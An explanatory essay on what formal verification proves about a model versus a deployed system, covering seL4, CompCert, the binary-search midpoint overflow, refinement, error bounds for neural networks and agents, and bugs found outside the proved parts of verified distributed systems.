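# Verifying a model of an AI system versus verifying the system that is deployed

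## What is proved when a system is called verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program, a chip or another engineered system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and processors, and researchers now apply it to neural networks and the software around them. When they call a program "verified", they normally mean that someone has described the program mathematically, stated precisely what it should do, and proved that the program, as described, does it.

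People outside the field tend to take "verified" to mean that the program cannot go wrong, which is a stronger claim than verification supports. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, alongside terms such as "invulnerable" or "bug free". The second result Google gave them for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining why the proofs do not provide such guarantees.

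Proofs about AI systems can be misunderstood in the same way. A proof about a neural network or an AI agent is about a mathematical description. The deployed system is a file of numbers, a program that computes with them, and often a set of tools. Whether the proof's conclusion applies to the deployed system depends on how the description relates to that system.

### The description, the requirement and the proof

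The *artifact* is the system that actually runs. The *formal model* is the mathematical description that represents it in the proof, and the *specification* states precisely what the system should do. Murray and van Oorschot define a proof as a mechanized deductive argument about a formal model, and conclude that proofs alone cannot establish properties of a deployed system. They argue that this holds even for proofs about compiled machine code, because those rely on a formal description of the processor's instructions, which is itself an idealization.

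Binary search is a good small example. It finds a target value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) implements it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification's precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that the list is sorted and its length fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position, the target is at that position, and if it returns −1, the target is not in the list.

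The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that every entry to the left of the current search interval is smaller than the target and every entry to the right is larger. At the start the interval is the whole list, so the invariant holds because no entries lie outside it. If the middle entry is too small, so is everything to its left, because the list is sorted, and the program can move the left edge past the middle while keeping the invariant true. The same reasoning works for the right edge. The interval shrinks on each pass, so the loop must end, and if it ends with an empty interval, the target is not in the list. Dafny passes these steps to an automated theorem prover, which checks them for all sorted lists at once.

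A test runs the artifact on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. Dasdan also ran 9,566 tests on Python versions of the algorithms, which is very few compared with the number of possible lists. As Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972, testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. One advantage of tests over proofs is that running a program exercises the compiler, the libraries and the chip along with the code, even if nobody has described them. Dasdan's proofs are about the Dafny code, so the tests are the only direct evidence for the Python versions, which Dasdan wrote to correspond to it.

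### What stays on trust

A *proof checker* is a program that takes a finished proof and confirms that each step follows from the rules of the logic. The checker can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and its result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof. This matters more now that AI systems write proofs in bulk. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent spent 11.4 hours writing proofs, but only after people had supplied the contracts that define correct behavior for the library's public functions. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), generative AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce candidate proofs, but has not by itself changed how much effort it takes to trust them.

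The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a proof to mean anything. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the term to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. The base includes the proof checker, the formal models of components such as the processor, and any components that nobody has modeled, such as the linker or the operating system.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker for proofs that a piece of machine code is safe to run on a Sparc processor, built to make the trusted base, the code a user has to trust, as small as possible. The trusted base came to under 2,700 lines, at a time when the trusted parts of Java virtual machines ran from 50,000 to 200,000. Of those lines, 1,865 specify what safety means, and 1,465 of these describe how the Sparc decodes and executes instructions. More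 than half of what a user has to trust is therefore a description of the processor. If that description is wrong, even a flawless checker will confirm a theorem about a machine that differs from the real one.

The *verification boundary* separates what has been proved from what is taken on trust, and engineers can move it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that 8,700 lines of C implement an abstract specification of the kernel, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The project has since reduced these assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users on some architectures no longer need to trust the compiler or linker, because an automatic tool verifies their output. About 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code remain outside the proof. A reader cannot learn these limits from the word "verified" alone.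 Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* calls the term overloaded, since it can cover anything from a proof that a program never divides by zero to a proof that all its behaviors match a full specification.

### From an intention to a machine

A series of *translations* connects what somebody wants from a system to what it does in use. Each translation turns one description into another, by hand or with a tool. A property of the formal model *transfers* when it also holds of the artifact. This requires a definite mathematical relation between the model and the artifact, and the property can be lost at any translation.

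The chain starts with an intention, which has no mathematical form. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a string until it reaches a given width. Several people have written formally verified versions, and many of those, perhaps all, misalign some Unicode text. Their proofs concern the length of the string as the programming language counts it, whereas users care about its width on the screen. The two usually agree, but combining marks can add to the length without adding to the width. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, lists this risk first among its remaining assumptions. An agent wrote the specification and a human reviewed it, but a correct proof of a wrong specification would still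 pass.

The formal model must contain whatever the property depends on. Murray and van Oorschot discuss an isolation proof for ARM processors whose model has registers and memory but no way for an attacker to measure time. The theorem can be correct and still not cover an attacker who learns secrets by timing.

The next link is between the model and the source code. When engineers write a model by hand alongside the program, they typically have only testing to show that the two correspond. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) observes this about software for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique. Engineers can close the gap by writing the program inside the proof tool and generating the running code from it, but then someone has to rewrite the software in that tool.

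A compiler turns the source into a binary, and compilers have bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) spells out the conditions of its theorem. If the compiler succeeds and the program executes with no undefined behavior (operations to which the C standard assigns no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array), the assembly code has the same observable behavior as the source. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert in a nuclear control system, where engineers strictly avoid the extensions that its proof leaves out. Many verified programs go through an ordinary compiler instead. The AI-written software in *The Prover Is the Judge* is an example. Its proofs are about source code, and the translation to machine code is trusted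 without proof.

The binary runs on a processor, which may not do what its manual describes. Proofs can cover part of this layer too. *Granite* (2026) removes a processor's circuit design from the trusted base, but the trusted base still includes a contract of about 700 lines describing the processor's instructions, a model of the memory, and the tool that writes the circuit out in a hardware language. Whether a proof could ever cover the physical chip is a separate question.

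Finally, a proof depends on assumptions about the system's environment. The seL4 proofs assume that only the CPU and its memory-management unit access memory directly. A network card that writes to memory on its own could overwrite the kernel, and the theorem would not rule this out. Computer Things adds that such conditions can change long after deployment, so verifying a system once is not enough.

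### The midpoint of a binary search

A binary search that Jon Bentley had both proved correct and tested broke in the middle of this chain. He presented it in a 1983 column and again in his book *Programming Pearls*. He knew the problem was harder than it looks. When he set it to professional programmers and gave them thirty minutes to test and fix their code, roughly 90% of them still had bugs in it.

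The problem is in the line that computes the middle position as (low + high) / 2 and drops any remainder. The line is correct for mathematical integers. If low ≤ high, then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, so half the sum lies between low and high. Rounding down cannot take it below low, because low is a whole number.

A signed 32-bit integer, however, can only hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, both fit, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, does not. Java keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the sum, which here means subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296) and getting −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, but the correct midpoint is 1,750,000,000. No list has an entry at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

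The same mistake was in Java's standard library for about nine years. A May 2004 report in OpenJDK's bug tracker (OpenJDK, 2004) describes a search through 1.1 billion bytes, all zero except the last, that crashed at index −1,064,671,149. Every probe finds a zero, so the search keeps moving right. The first five midpoints are correct, but on the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999. Their sum wraps around to −2,129,342,297, and half of that, rounded down, is the index in the error message. The report classes the bug as one that "can be reproduced rarely", though by this arithmetic it should happen every time with an array like that.

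Most programmers learned of the bug two years later from *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006). Bloch had written the Java version and was shocked to find the same bug in Bentley's. It appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, a size that was inconceivable in the 1980s, so Bentley's tests had no realistic chance of finding it. One repair is low + (high − low) / 2, which in the example gives 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000, and no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch's first repair for C was also flawed, because it added two signed numbers and relied on the overflow wrapping around, which the C standard does not guarantee. Bloch corrected the post in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

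Bentley had at least partly seen the gap in his proof. Bertrand Meyer recalls in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called it "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would prove the program free of errors such as word overflow. Computer Things classifies the error as proving the wrong property, but concedes that one could equally call it a false assumption that integers never overflow. It seems more useful to locate the fault in the formal model's arithmetic, because whether the midpoint formula is correct depends on where it runs. Python's standard library still computes midpoints by halving low + high, as Dasdan notes, and gets correct answers because Python's integers grow as large as they need to. A modern verifier does not remove the problem by itself. Dafny's integers are also unbounded, and Dafny rejects the formula only because Dasdan added an assertion that low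 + high must stay within the 32-bit limit.

### The same chain for an AI system

Textbooks define a neural network as a function on real numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, adds another list of numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. A typical theorem about such a function is that small changes to a given input, up to a stated size, cannot change the network's answer. The goal is usually much broader, for instance that a car should recognize pedestrians, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

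Training produces weights in a finite number format, so the computer rounds as it calculates. To save memory, engineers often convert the weights to a coarser format, which is called quantization. With 4 bits per weight there are only 16 possible codes, and the quantized file defines a different function from the original. The inference code, which loads the file and does the arithmetic, can also change the result by doing operations in a different order. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. This is a milder form of the midpoint problem, in which an identity that holds for real numbers fails for the numbers in the machine.

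An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it instructions in a prompt, and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A developer can change what the agent does by editing the prompt or adding a tool, without changing the model's weights.

Some people who want assurance about AI systems prove things about the code or the network itself, while others prove things about a formal model of it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), for example, has machine-checked theorems about a formal model of a runtime that controls what AI programs may do. The guarantees transfer to the deployed runtime only if it implements the model faithfully. Much of the evidence that it does comes from tests, including over 70,000 randomly generated sequences of instructions on which the runtime and a formal specification of its logic never disagreed.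 This is good evidence, but as Dijkstra pointed out, testing can reveal bugs and cannot prove that there are none.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. They often do this by studying a *replacement network*, which is trained to reproduce the output of some part of the original using components that a person can label. Whether their conclusions apply to the original depends on the replacement's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the original, on which inputs and by what measure.

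A simplified model of an agent's behavior leaves out the network. The usual form is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 90% chance of carrying on, a 9% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of deleting something it should not. The chance that it eventually makes such a deletion is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01), exactly 10%. But the 1% is an estimate, probably taken from logs. If the true figure is 2% and the chance of finishing is still 9%, the answer is about 18%, and checking the algebra would not reveal the error.

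Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* describes model checking, the standard technique for analyzing such models, as exhaustive testing of a simplified version of the system. When the analysis finds a bug, someone still has to check whether the bug is in the original program or came from the simplification. When it finds none, the result is reassuring only if the simplified version includes everything the original can do. A chain estimated from logs may well lack a state that the agent has not reached yet.

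## When does a proof about a model carry over to the real system?

Several mathematical relations can connect a formal model to the real system, and the relation determines which conclusions about the model also hold for the system. The strongest accounts for everything the system can do, while the weakest covers only inputs like those already tested. Engineers have established the strongest relation for kernels and compilers. People who work with neural networks and agents usually have only a bound on an error or a probability, or a sample of tested inputs.

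### Refinement

Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* defines a lower-level description of a system as implementing a higher-level one if the higher-level description allows every externally visible behavior that the lower-level one allows. This relation is called *refinement*. The lower-level description may allow fewer behaviors than the higher-level one.

MIT's *Notes for 6.826 lecture 6* use a memory with a cache as a simple example. The formal model is a table with one value for each address. A write replaces a value and a read returns it. The real system also has a cache, a small fast store that holds copies of some entries. Writes go to the cache first, and the hardware copies them to main memory later. To show that nobody can tell the two systems apart by reading and writing, the proof pairs each state of the real system with a table. The table's value at an address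 is the cached value if there is one, and otherwise the value in main memory. The proof then checks that the model can match each kind of step the real system takes. A write changes the cache, and the model can make the same change to the table. A read returns the value in the table. When the hardware copies a value to main memory and drops it from the cache, the table doesn't change, so the model can match this step by doing nothing.

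This kind of argument is a forward simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, define it as a relation between concrete states and abstract states that meets two conditions:

- Every concrete start state is related to some abstract start state.
- If the concrete system can step from s to t, and the abstract state u is related to s, then the abstract system can get from u to some state related to t, in zero or more steps, with the same visible actions.

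The abstract and concrete systems start in related states, and each concrete step leaves them in related states again. By induction, a concrete run of any length has an abstract run with the same visible behavior.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, and such properties transfer from the formal model to the artifact. As Abadi and Lamport point out, a bad thing that happens at all must happen within some finite time. If the artifact could produce a bad sequence of visible actions, the model could produce the same sequence, which would contradict the proof that the model never does. The engineer has to check only single steps, not whole runs, and the conclusion holds for every input.

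Lynch and Vaandrager also prove that forward simulations compose. If the binary simulates the source code and the source code simulates the specification, the binary simulates the specification. Real systems go through long chains of translations, and composition lets people prove each step separately, then combine the proofs to cover the whole chain.

A correct artifact can still fail a step-by-step comparison with its model. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One chooses all ten before it displays any, and the other chooses each value as it displays it. Their visible behavior is identical, but the system that chooses early has already fixed its second value by the time it shows the first, so that value may not match the one the other system chooses next. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding bookkeeping variables to the lower-level description,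 including a "prophecy variable" that makes the choice early without changing the visible behavior.

Refinement does not preserve every property. It does not guarantee progress, because a machine that never does anything has no steps to match, so it refines any specification that only restricts what may happen. A proof that each request eventually gets an answer has to be done separately. Refinement also covers only the behavior that is visible in the model. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros after using it. An optimizing compiler may delete that instruction because nothing later reads the zeros. The program's inputs and outputs are unchanged, so the compiled code refines the source, but the key is still in memory.

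Making everything an attacker could see part of the visible behavior isn't enough to preserve confidentiality. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows this with a very small system. The system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the specification leaves open which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of the original, because it does only things the original could have done, yet it leaks the secret every time.

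This happens because confidentiality is a property of a set of runs. Whether an output of 1 leaks anything depends on what the system would have done with a different secret, so nobody can tell from that output alone. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. Refinement removes runs, so it preserves exactly those hyperproperties that removing runs cannot violate. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives a practical way to recognize many of these. A requirement that any two runs agree in some respect survives, since removing runs cannot create a disagreement. A requirement that each run have some corresponding other run may fail, since refinement may remove the other run. So a confidentiality proof can carry over if the requirement takes the first form, for example that runs which look alike to an outsider at the start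 must always continue to look alike. The tiny system above fails that stricter requirement even before refinement, because its output can vary while the outsider's starting view stays the same.

### Sound over-approximation

In a refinement proof, somebody usually writes the abstract description first and then shows that the program obeys it. An automatic analyzer instead computes the abstract description from the program. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory behind this, called abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. Abstract interpretation replaces the set of values a program could produce, which is usually too complicated to write down, with a simpler set that contains it.

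For example, suppose a neural network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and has two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum. An analyzer that tracks intervals computes that each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. But the two units are never both positive, so the output, which equals the absolute value of x, never exceeds 1.

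The analyzer's interval is too wide, but it is *sound* because it contains every value the network can produce. For this to hold in general, whenever an abstract operation's input set contains all the real input values, its output set must contain all the real output values. If the first set contains every allowed input, then by induction the last set contains every possible output.

Claims that something never happens therefore transfer. If nothing in the interval from 0 to 2 exceeds 3, no output of the network exceeds 3. Claims that something can happen do not, because the abstract set may contain values that the network never produces, such as 2 in this example. The analyzer also cannot prove some true claims that are close to the limit. The network's output never exceeds 1.5, but the analyzer will report a possible violation. Patrick Cousot's overview, *Abstract Interpretation*, calls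 such reports false alarms and explains that no general analyzer can always finish, always be sound and never raise one, because the underlying problem is undecidable. Designers can greatly reduce false alarms for particular kinds of program, for example by tracking how two quantities depend on each other, which would have solved the problem here.

To show that something can happen, engineers need a test instead. One run that produces 0.9 proves that the network can output 0.9.

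An analysis is sound only with respect to the object it analyzes. An interval that contains every output of the network in real-number arithmetic may leave out an output that a computer produces by rounding. For the proof to carry over, either the analyzer has to include rounding in its abstract operations, or someone has to separately bound how much the running network's outputs can differ from those of the network in the proof.

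### Small errors and a proved margin

Refinement does not allow even small numerical differences. If the model allows only an output of 0.300 and the machine outputs 0.301, the machine does not refine the model. A proof about the model can still carry over despite small errors if it establishes the property with a margin larger than those errors. For example, if the requirement is that the output stays below 1, the difference between 0.300 and 0.301 hardly matters.

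An error in one layer of a network passes through every later layer, so bounding the total error requires two numbers for each layer. The first, eᵢ, is the most that layer i's output in the running system can differ from its output in the model when both get the same input. The second, Lᵢ, is the *Lipschitz constant* of the model's layer, which means that two inputs a distance d apart produce outputs at most Lᵢ·d apart. The distance between two lists of numbers here is the largest difference in any one position.

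Let dᵢ be the distance between the running network and the model after layer i. Both start from the same input, so d₀ = 0. At layer i, the running network applies its own version of the layer to its own slightly wrong values. Compare this in two stages. Swapping the running layer for the model's layer, on the same values, changes the result by at most eᵢ. Swapping the slightly wrong values for the model's values then changes it by at most Lᵢ·dᵢ₋₁. So

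dᵢ ≤ eᵢ + Lᵢ·dᵢ₋₁.

Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

dₙ ≤ Σᵢ eᵢ · (Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Lₙ).

Each layer's error counts once, multiplied by the stretching of all the later layers.

Suppose each of a network's ten layers introduces an error of at most 0.01, and a proof shows that the model's output stays at least 0.5 below a forbidden value. If every layer's Lipschitz constant is 1, the total error is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the running network stays at least 0.4 below the forbidden value and the property transfers. If every constant is 2, the error bound is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ⋯ + 512) = 10.23, about twenty times the margin, and the proof no longer establishes the property for the running network. About half of that bound comes from the first layer, because each of the nine later layers can double its error. The bound reaches the 0.5 margin when every constant is about 1.33.

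The constants are usually larger than that. With distance measured as above, the constant of an ordinary layer can be as large as the sum of the sizes of the weights going into one unit. A unit with 100 weights of average size 0.1 already gives 10. Ten such layers with the same 0.01 errors would give a bound above 11 million. The real error may be far smaller, because the bound assumes that every error points in the worst direction and every layer stretches it as far as possible, while in practice errors partly cancel. But a proof cannot assume cancellation that nobody has proved. The error bound in *BlockCert*, a method for certifying interpretable copies of parts of a language model, is of this type.

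The error limits also have to hold for every value the running network can encounter. For a layer whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, rounding 100 weights by at most 0.0001 each changes a unit's value by at most 0.01, which might be where a figure like the one above comes from. With inputs up to 50, the same rounding could change it by 0.5. Machine arithmetic can also differ from mathematical arithmetic by much more, as when the overflow in binary search put the midpoint off by 2³¹.

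Some properties have no margin. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and in the simplest setting the software picks the token with the highest score. If the top two scores are 5.00 and 4.95 and each can be off by 0.1, the running model may pick a different token than the verified model. The two versions are then continuing different texts, so a bound on how much their layers differ when given the same input no longer applies. More often, the software picks tokens at random, using probabilities derived from the scores. In that case, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the two versions' probabilities are.

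### Closeness in probability

When a system acts at random, people usually want to bound how often it fails. Refinement does not guarantee such a bound, because if a specification allows an agent either to finish a task or to give up, an agent that always gives up is a refinement of it. Clarkson and Schneider give a limit on mean response time over all runs as an example of a hyperproperty. Refinement can also violate this limit, by keeping only the slow runs. Lamport and Schneider note that claims about the probability that a system does something need a probability measure on its behaviors, which a list of allowed behaviors does not include.

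The difference between two probability distributions is usually measured by the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a file at some step in the model and a 1.1% chance in the real system. If no other outcome of that step is more likely in the real system than in the model, the distance is 0.001.

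Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution over the next step is within 0.001 of the agent's, meaning that the two distributions share at least 99.9% of their probability. If the model and the agent run side by side, their random choices can be linked so that, as long as they have matched up to that point, they take the same next step with probability at least 0.999. Linking the choices doesn't change how either behaves on its own. The probability that they match for all 200 steps is then at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819, so the probability that they differ at some step is at most about 0.181.

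When two runs match, they either both fail or both succeed, so the failure rates of the model and the agent can differ by at most 0.181. If someone has proved that the model fails in at most 1% of runs, we can conclude only that the agent fails in at most about 19%, even though the two differ by just one part in a thousand per step.

The actual risk can come close to this bound. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like its model, except that once in every thousand steps, on average, it does something disastrous that the model leaves out. Over 200 steps, it has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once. The remaining runs still carry the model's own 1% risk, which brings the total to just under 19%. To bring the bound down to 2%, the per-step distance would have to be about 0.00005, twenty times smaller.

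The requirement that this hold "whatever has happened so far" is demanding. Suppose an agent strictly alternates between searching and writing. A model that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin gets both frequencies exactly right, but it puts the chance of a second search straight after the first at one half, when the real chance is 0. Estimating a Markov chain from an agent's logs averages over histories in the same way, unless the chain's states record everything about the past that affects the agent's next step. The averages can be very accurate even when the model's probability for a particular sequence of steps is badly wrong.

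Proving that a model stays close to the real system for every possible history requires a mathematical argument about both, because even a short conversation has far more possible versions than anyone could sample.

### Agreement on a sample

Often the only evidence that a model matches an artifact is that someone compared them on many inputs. Suppose both are deterministic, and they agree on 3,000 inputs drawn independently from some distribution. If p is the true disagreement rate on that distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So if the true rate were above 0.1%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this by saying that the rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound.

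A service that handles a million requests a day could have a thousand disagreements daily, a rate of 0.1%, and still be consistent with the test. More seriously, the bound applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. A sample of ordinary customer questions gives no bound for questions in another language or for inputs designed to cause trouble. An attacker needs only one input on which the model and the deployed system differ, and can search for it. The bound also assumes that the inputs are independent, and three thousand slight variations of the same thirty questions are much closer to thirty trials than to 3,000.

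What counts as one trial also matters. Suppose someone takes 3,000 single steps at random from an agent's 200-step tasks, and a model predicts every one correctly. The disagreement rate per step is then at most about 0.1%, so a task contains up to 0.2 disagreements on average, and as many as one task in five could contain one. Comparing 3,000 complete tasks instead would require checking 600,000 steps, but if the model predicted all of them correctly, the disagreement rate per task would be at most about 0.1%.

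Relying on samples also means that the proof may add very little. Suppose somebody proves that a surrogate never fails, then finds no disagreement with the real system in 3,000 trials. They can conclude that the real system fails on at most about 0.1% of such inputs. But running the real system on the same 3,000 inputs and seeing no failures would support the same conclusion without a surrogate or a proof. Although the proof covers all inputs, the surrogate's agreement with the real system was only tested on a sample, so the conclusion about the real system is no stronger than a test result. The surrogate is useful here mainly when people cannot tell from an output whether it is a failure.

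### Proving the translator or checking the translation

For a system built by tools, an engineer can establish whichever relation they want in two ways. They can prove once that the tool always produces a correct result, or they can check each result without verifying the tool itself.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, is the best-known example of proving the tool correct. Refinement requires that the compiled program does nothing the source program could not do. It is often easier to prove the converse, that the compiled program can do what the source program does. Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) notes that the two statements are equivalent when each program has exactly one possible behavior, because a compiled program that can do what the source program does can then do nothing else. The work took about 50,000 lines of proof code and four person-years, according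 to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011).

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each compilation instead of verifying the compiler. They objected that even a minor change to a verified compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving it. In their approach, an ordinary compiler runs first, and an analyzer then compares its output with the source. If the analyzer can show that the output refines the source, it produces a proof, which a very simple checker confirms. If it cannot, it produces a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

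Their example is a small program in Signal, a language for control systems. The program reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number. Each output takes one step in Signal but seven or eight in the C code that the compiler produces, which sets flags, decides whether to read, computes the output and stores it. Partway through these steps, the C variables don't correspond to anything in the Signal program, so the analyzer compares the two programs at only one point in the loop, where the new values are complete. It treats the Signal program as unchanged during the steps in between, much as the memory table stays unchanged while the hardware empties its cache.

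Pnueli and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot work for two arbitrary programs. Their analyzer can find the correspondence automatically because it is designed around how this particular compiler lays out its code, and another compiler would need its own version. Checking also has a failure mode that a verified compiler lacks. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* says that the build stops if the check fails, and that one has to hope this seldom happens. The check may even fail on a correct translation, just as a sound analyzer raises false alarms. The advantage of checking is that the compiler can be a black box. The tool that lets some seL4 users stop trusting their compiler works on this principle.

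Verified compilers and translation checks both rely on mathematical descriptions of the source language and the target, and their conclusions hold only if both descriptions are correct. They also carry over to the deployed system only if the verified compiler was the one used, or the translation check was done on the same file that was later installed.

For AI systems, checking each result of a tool is usually more realistic than proving the tool correct. A proof about a tool that compresses neural networks would need an error bound that holds for every possible set of weights, and for some sets of weights no useful bound exists. Bounding the errors for one compressed file is much easier. That bound holds only for that file, so someone has to repeat the calculation every time the developer retrains the network or compresses it differently.

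## Where have verified programs failed outside the part that was proved?

Even a proof that carries over perfectly to the deployed program covers only part of its code. Testers have looked for errors in both the proved and unproved parts of several verified systems, including distributed systems, a C compiler and a compression library. Nearly all the errors they found were in the unproved parts.

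### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on changes even when machines crash or messages go missing. These protocols are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three implementations with machine-checked proofs. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

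The team read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs known from one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers under a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs and conditions. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors, all of which can happen with a real operating system or network.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in the systems it examined. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

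One bug in Chapar shows how a correct theorem can fail to protect a user. Chapar stores data and is meant to guarantee that anyone who can see the effect of a change can also see the change. Suppose client A sets the entry "key" to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting "key-effect" to "Reply". The servers send each other these changes over UDP, a simple network protocol that may deliver a packet twice. Suppose the packet with A's first change reaches client C's server again, after all the others. Before applying a change, the server checks that it has already applied every earlier change it depends on. The old change passes this check, so the server applies it again and "key" goes back to "NA". Client C can now read the reply but not the request that prompted it.

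Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its implementation used UDP, which is unreliable. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the communication properties in their formal model hold. They suggested several repairs, one of which was to stop using UDP.

It is harder to say whether a bug in Verdi was inside or outside the proved part. When a server comes back after being offline, the leading server lists the log entries it missed. The function that does this takes one entry, calls itself to handle the rest, and only then attaches the entry to the result, so each call stays in memory until the ones after it finish. If the returning server is more than 500,000 requests behind, the calls fill the memory set aside for them and the leader crashes. The returning server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually bring down the whole system.

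Verdi's tools generated this function from verified code. Its logic is correct, but the formal model has no limit on memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime, so they can say they found no errors in the verified components. That classification is reasonable, but a user who knew only that the function was verified would not have expected it to crash.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, which ran the Dafny verifier on each file and read the printed output to see whether the proofs had succeeded. If Z3, Dafny's automatic prover, crashed, Dafny still printed its usual summary with the number of errors Z3 had found, followed by a separate message reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary. If Z3 crashed before finding any errors, NuBuild treated the file as verified and built the program, even if the program asserted something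 false. This could easily happen in practice because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, which prevented Z3 from running.

IronFleet's specification also omitted a feature of its servers, which recognize repeated requests and carry out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently, but they added a comment to make the limit clear. Fonseca's team then built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reruns the verifier. If the program still verifies, the specification probably doesn't require whatever the disabled code did. People have also found errors in the specifications and translators of verified cryptographic libraries.

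Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems for protocol bugs and found none. To see how common such bugs are elsewhere, they went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. They found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. Verification may have eliminated these bugs from the verified systems, but they warn against comparing the counts directly because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

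A verified component should fail less often because a bug survives in it only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. A single mistake is enough to leave a bug in the connecting code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, had no bugs in its connecting code.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's theorems are about safety, which does not guarantee progress, so extending them to the connecting code would not necessarily have ruled these failures out.

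### Random programs and a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

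Comparing compilers' results is valid only if the C standard allows exactly one result for the test program. Csmith must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior and any dependence on 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

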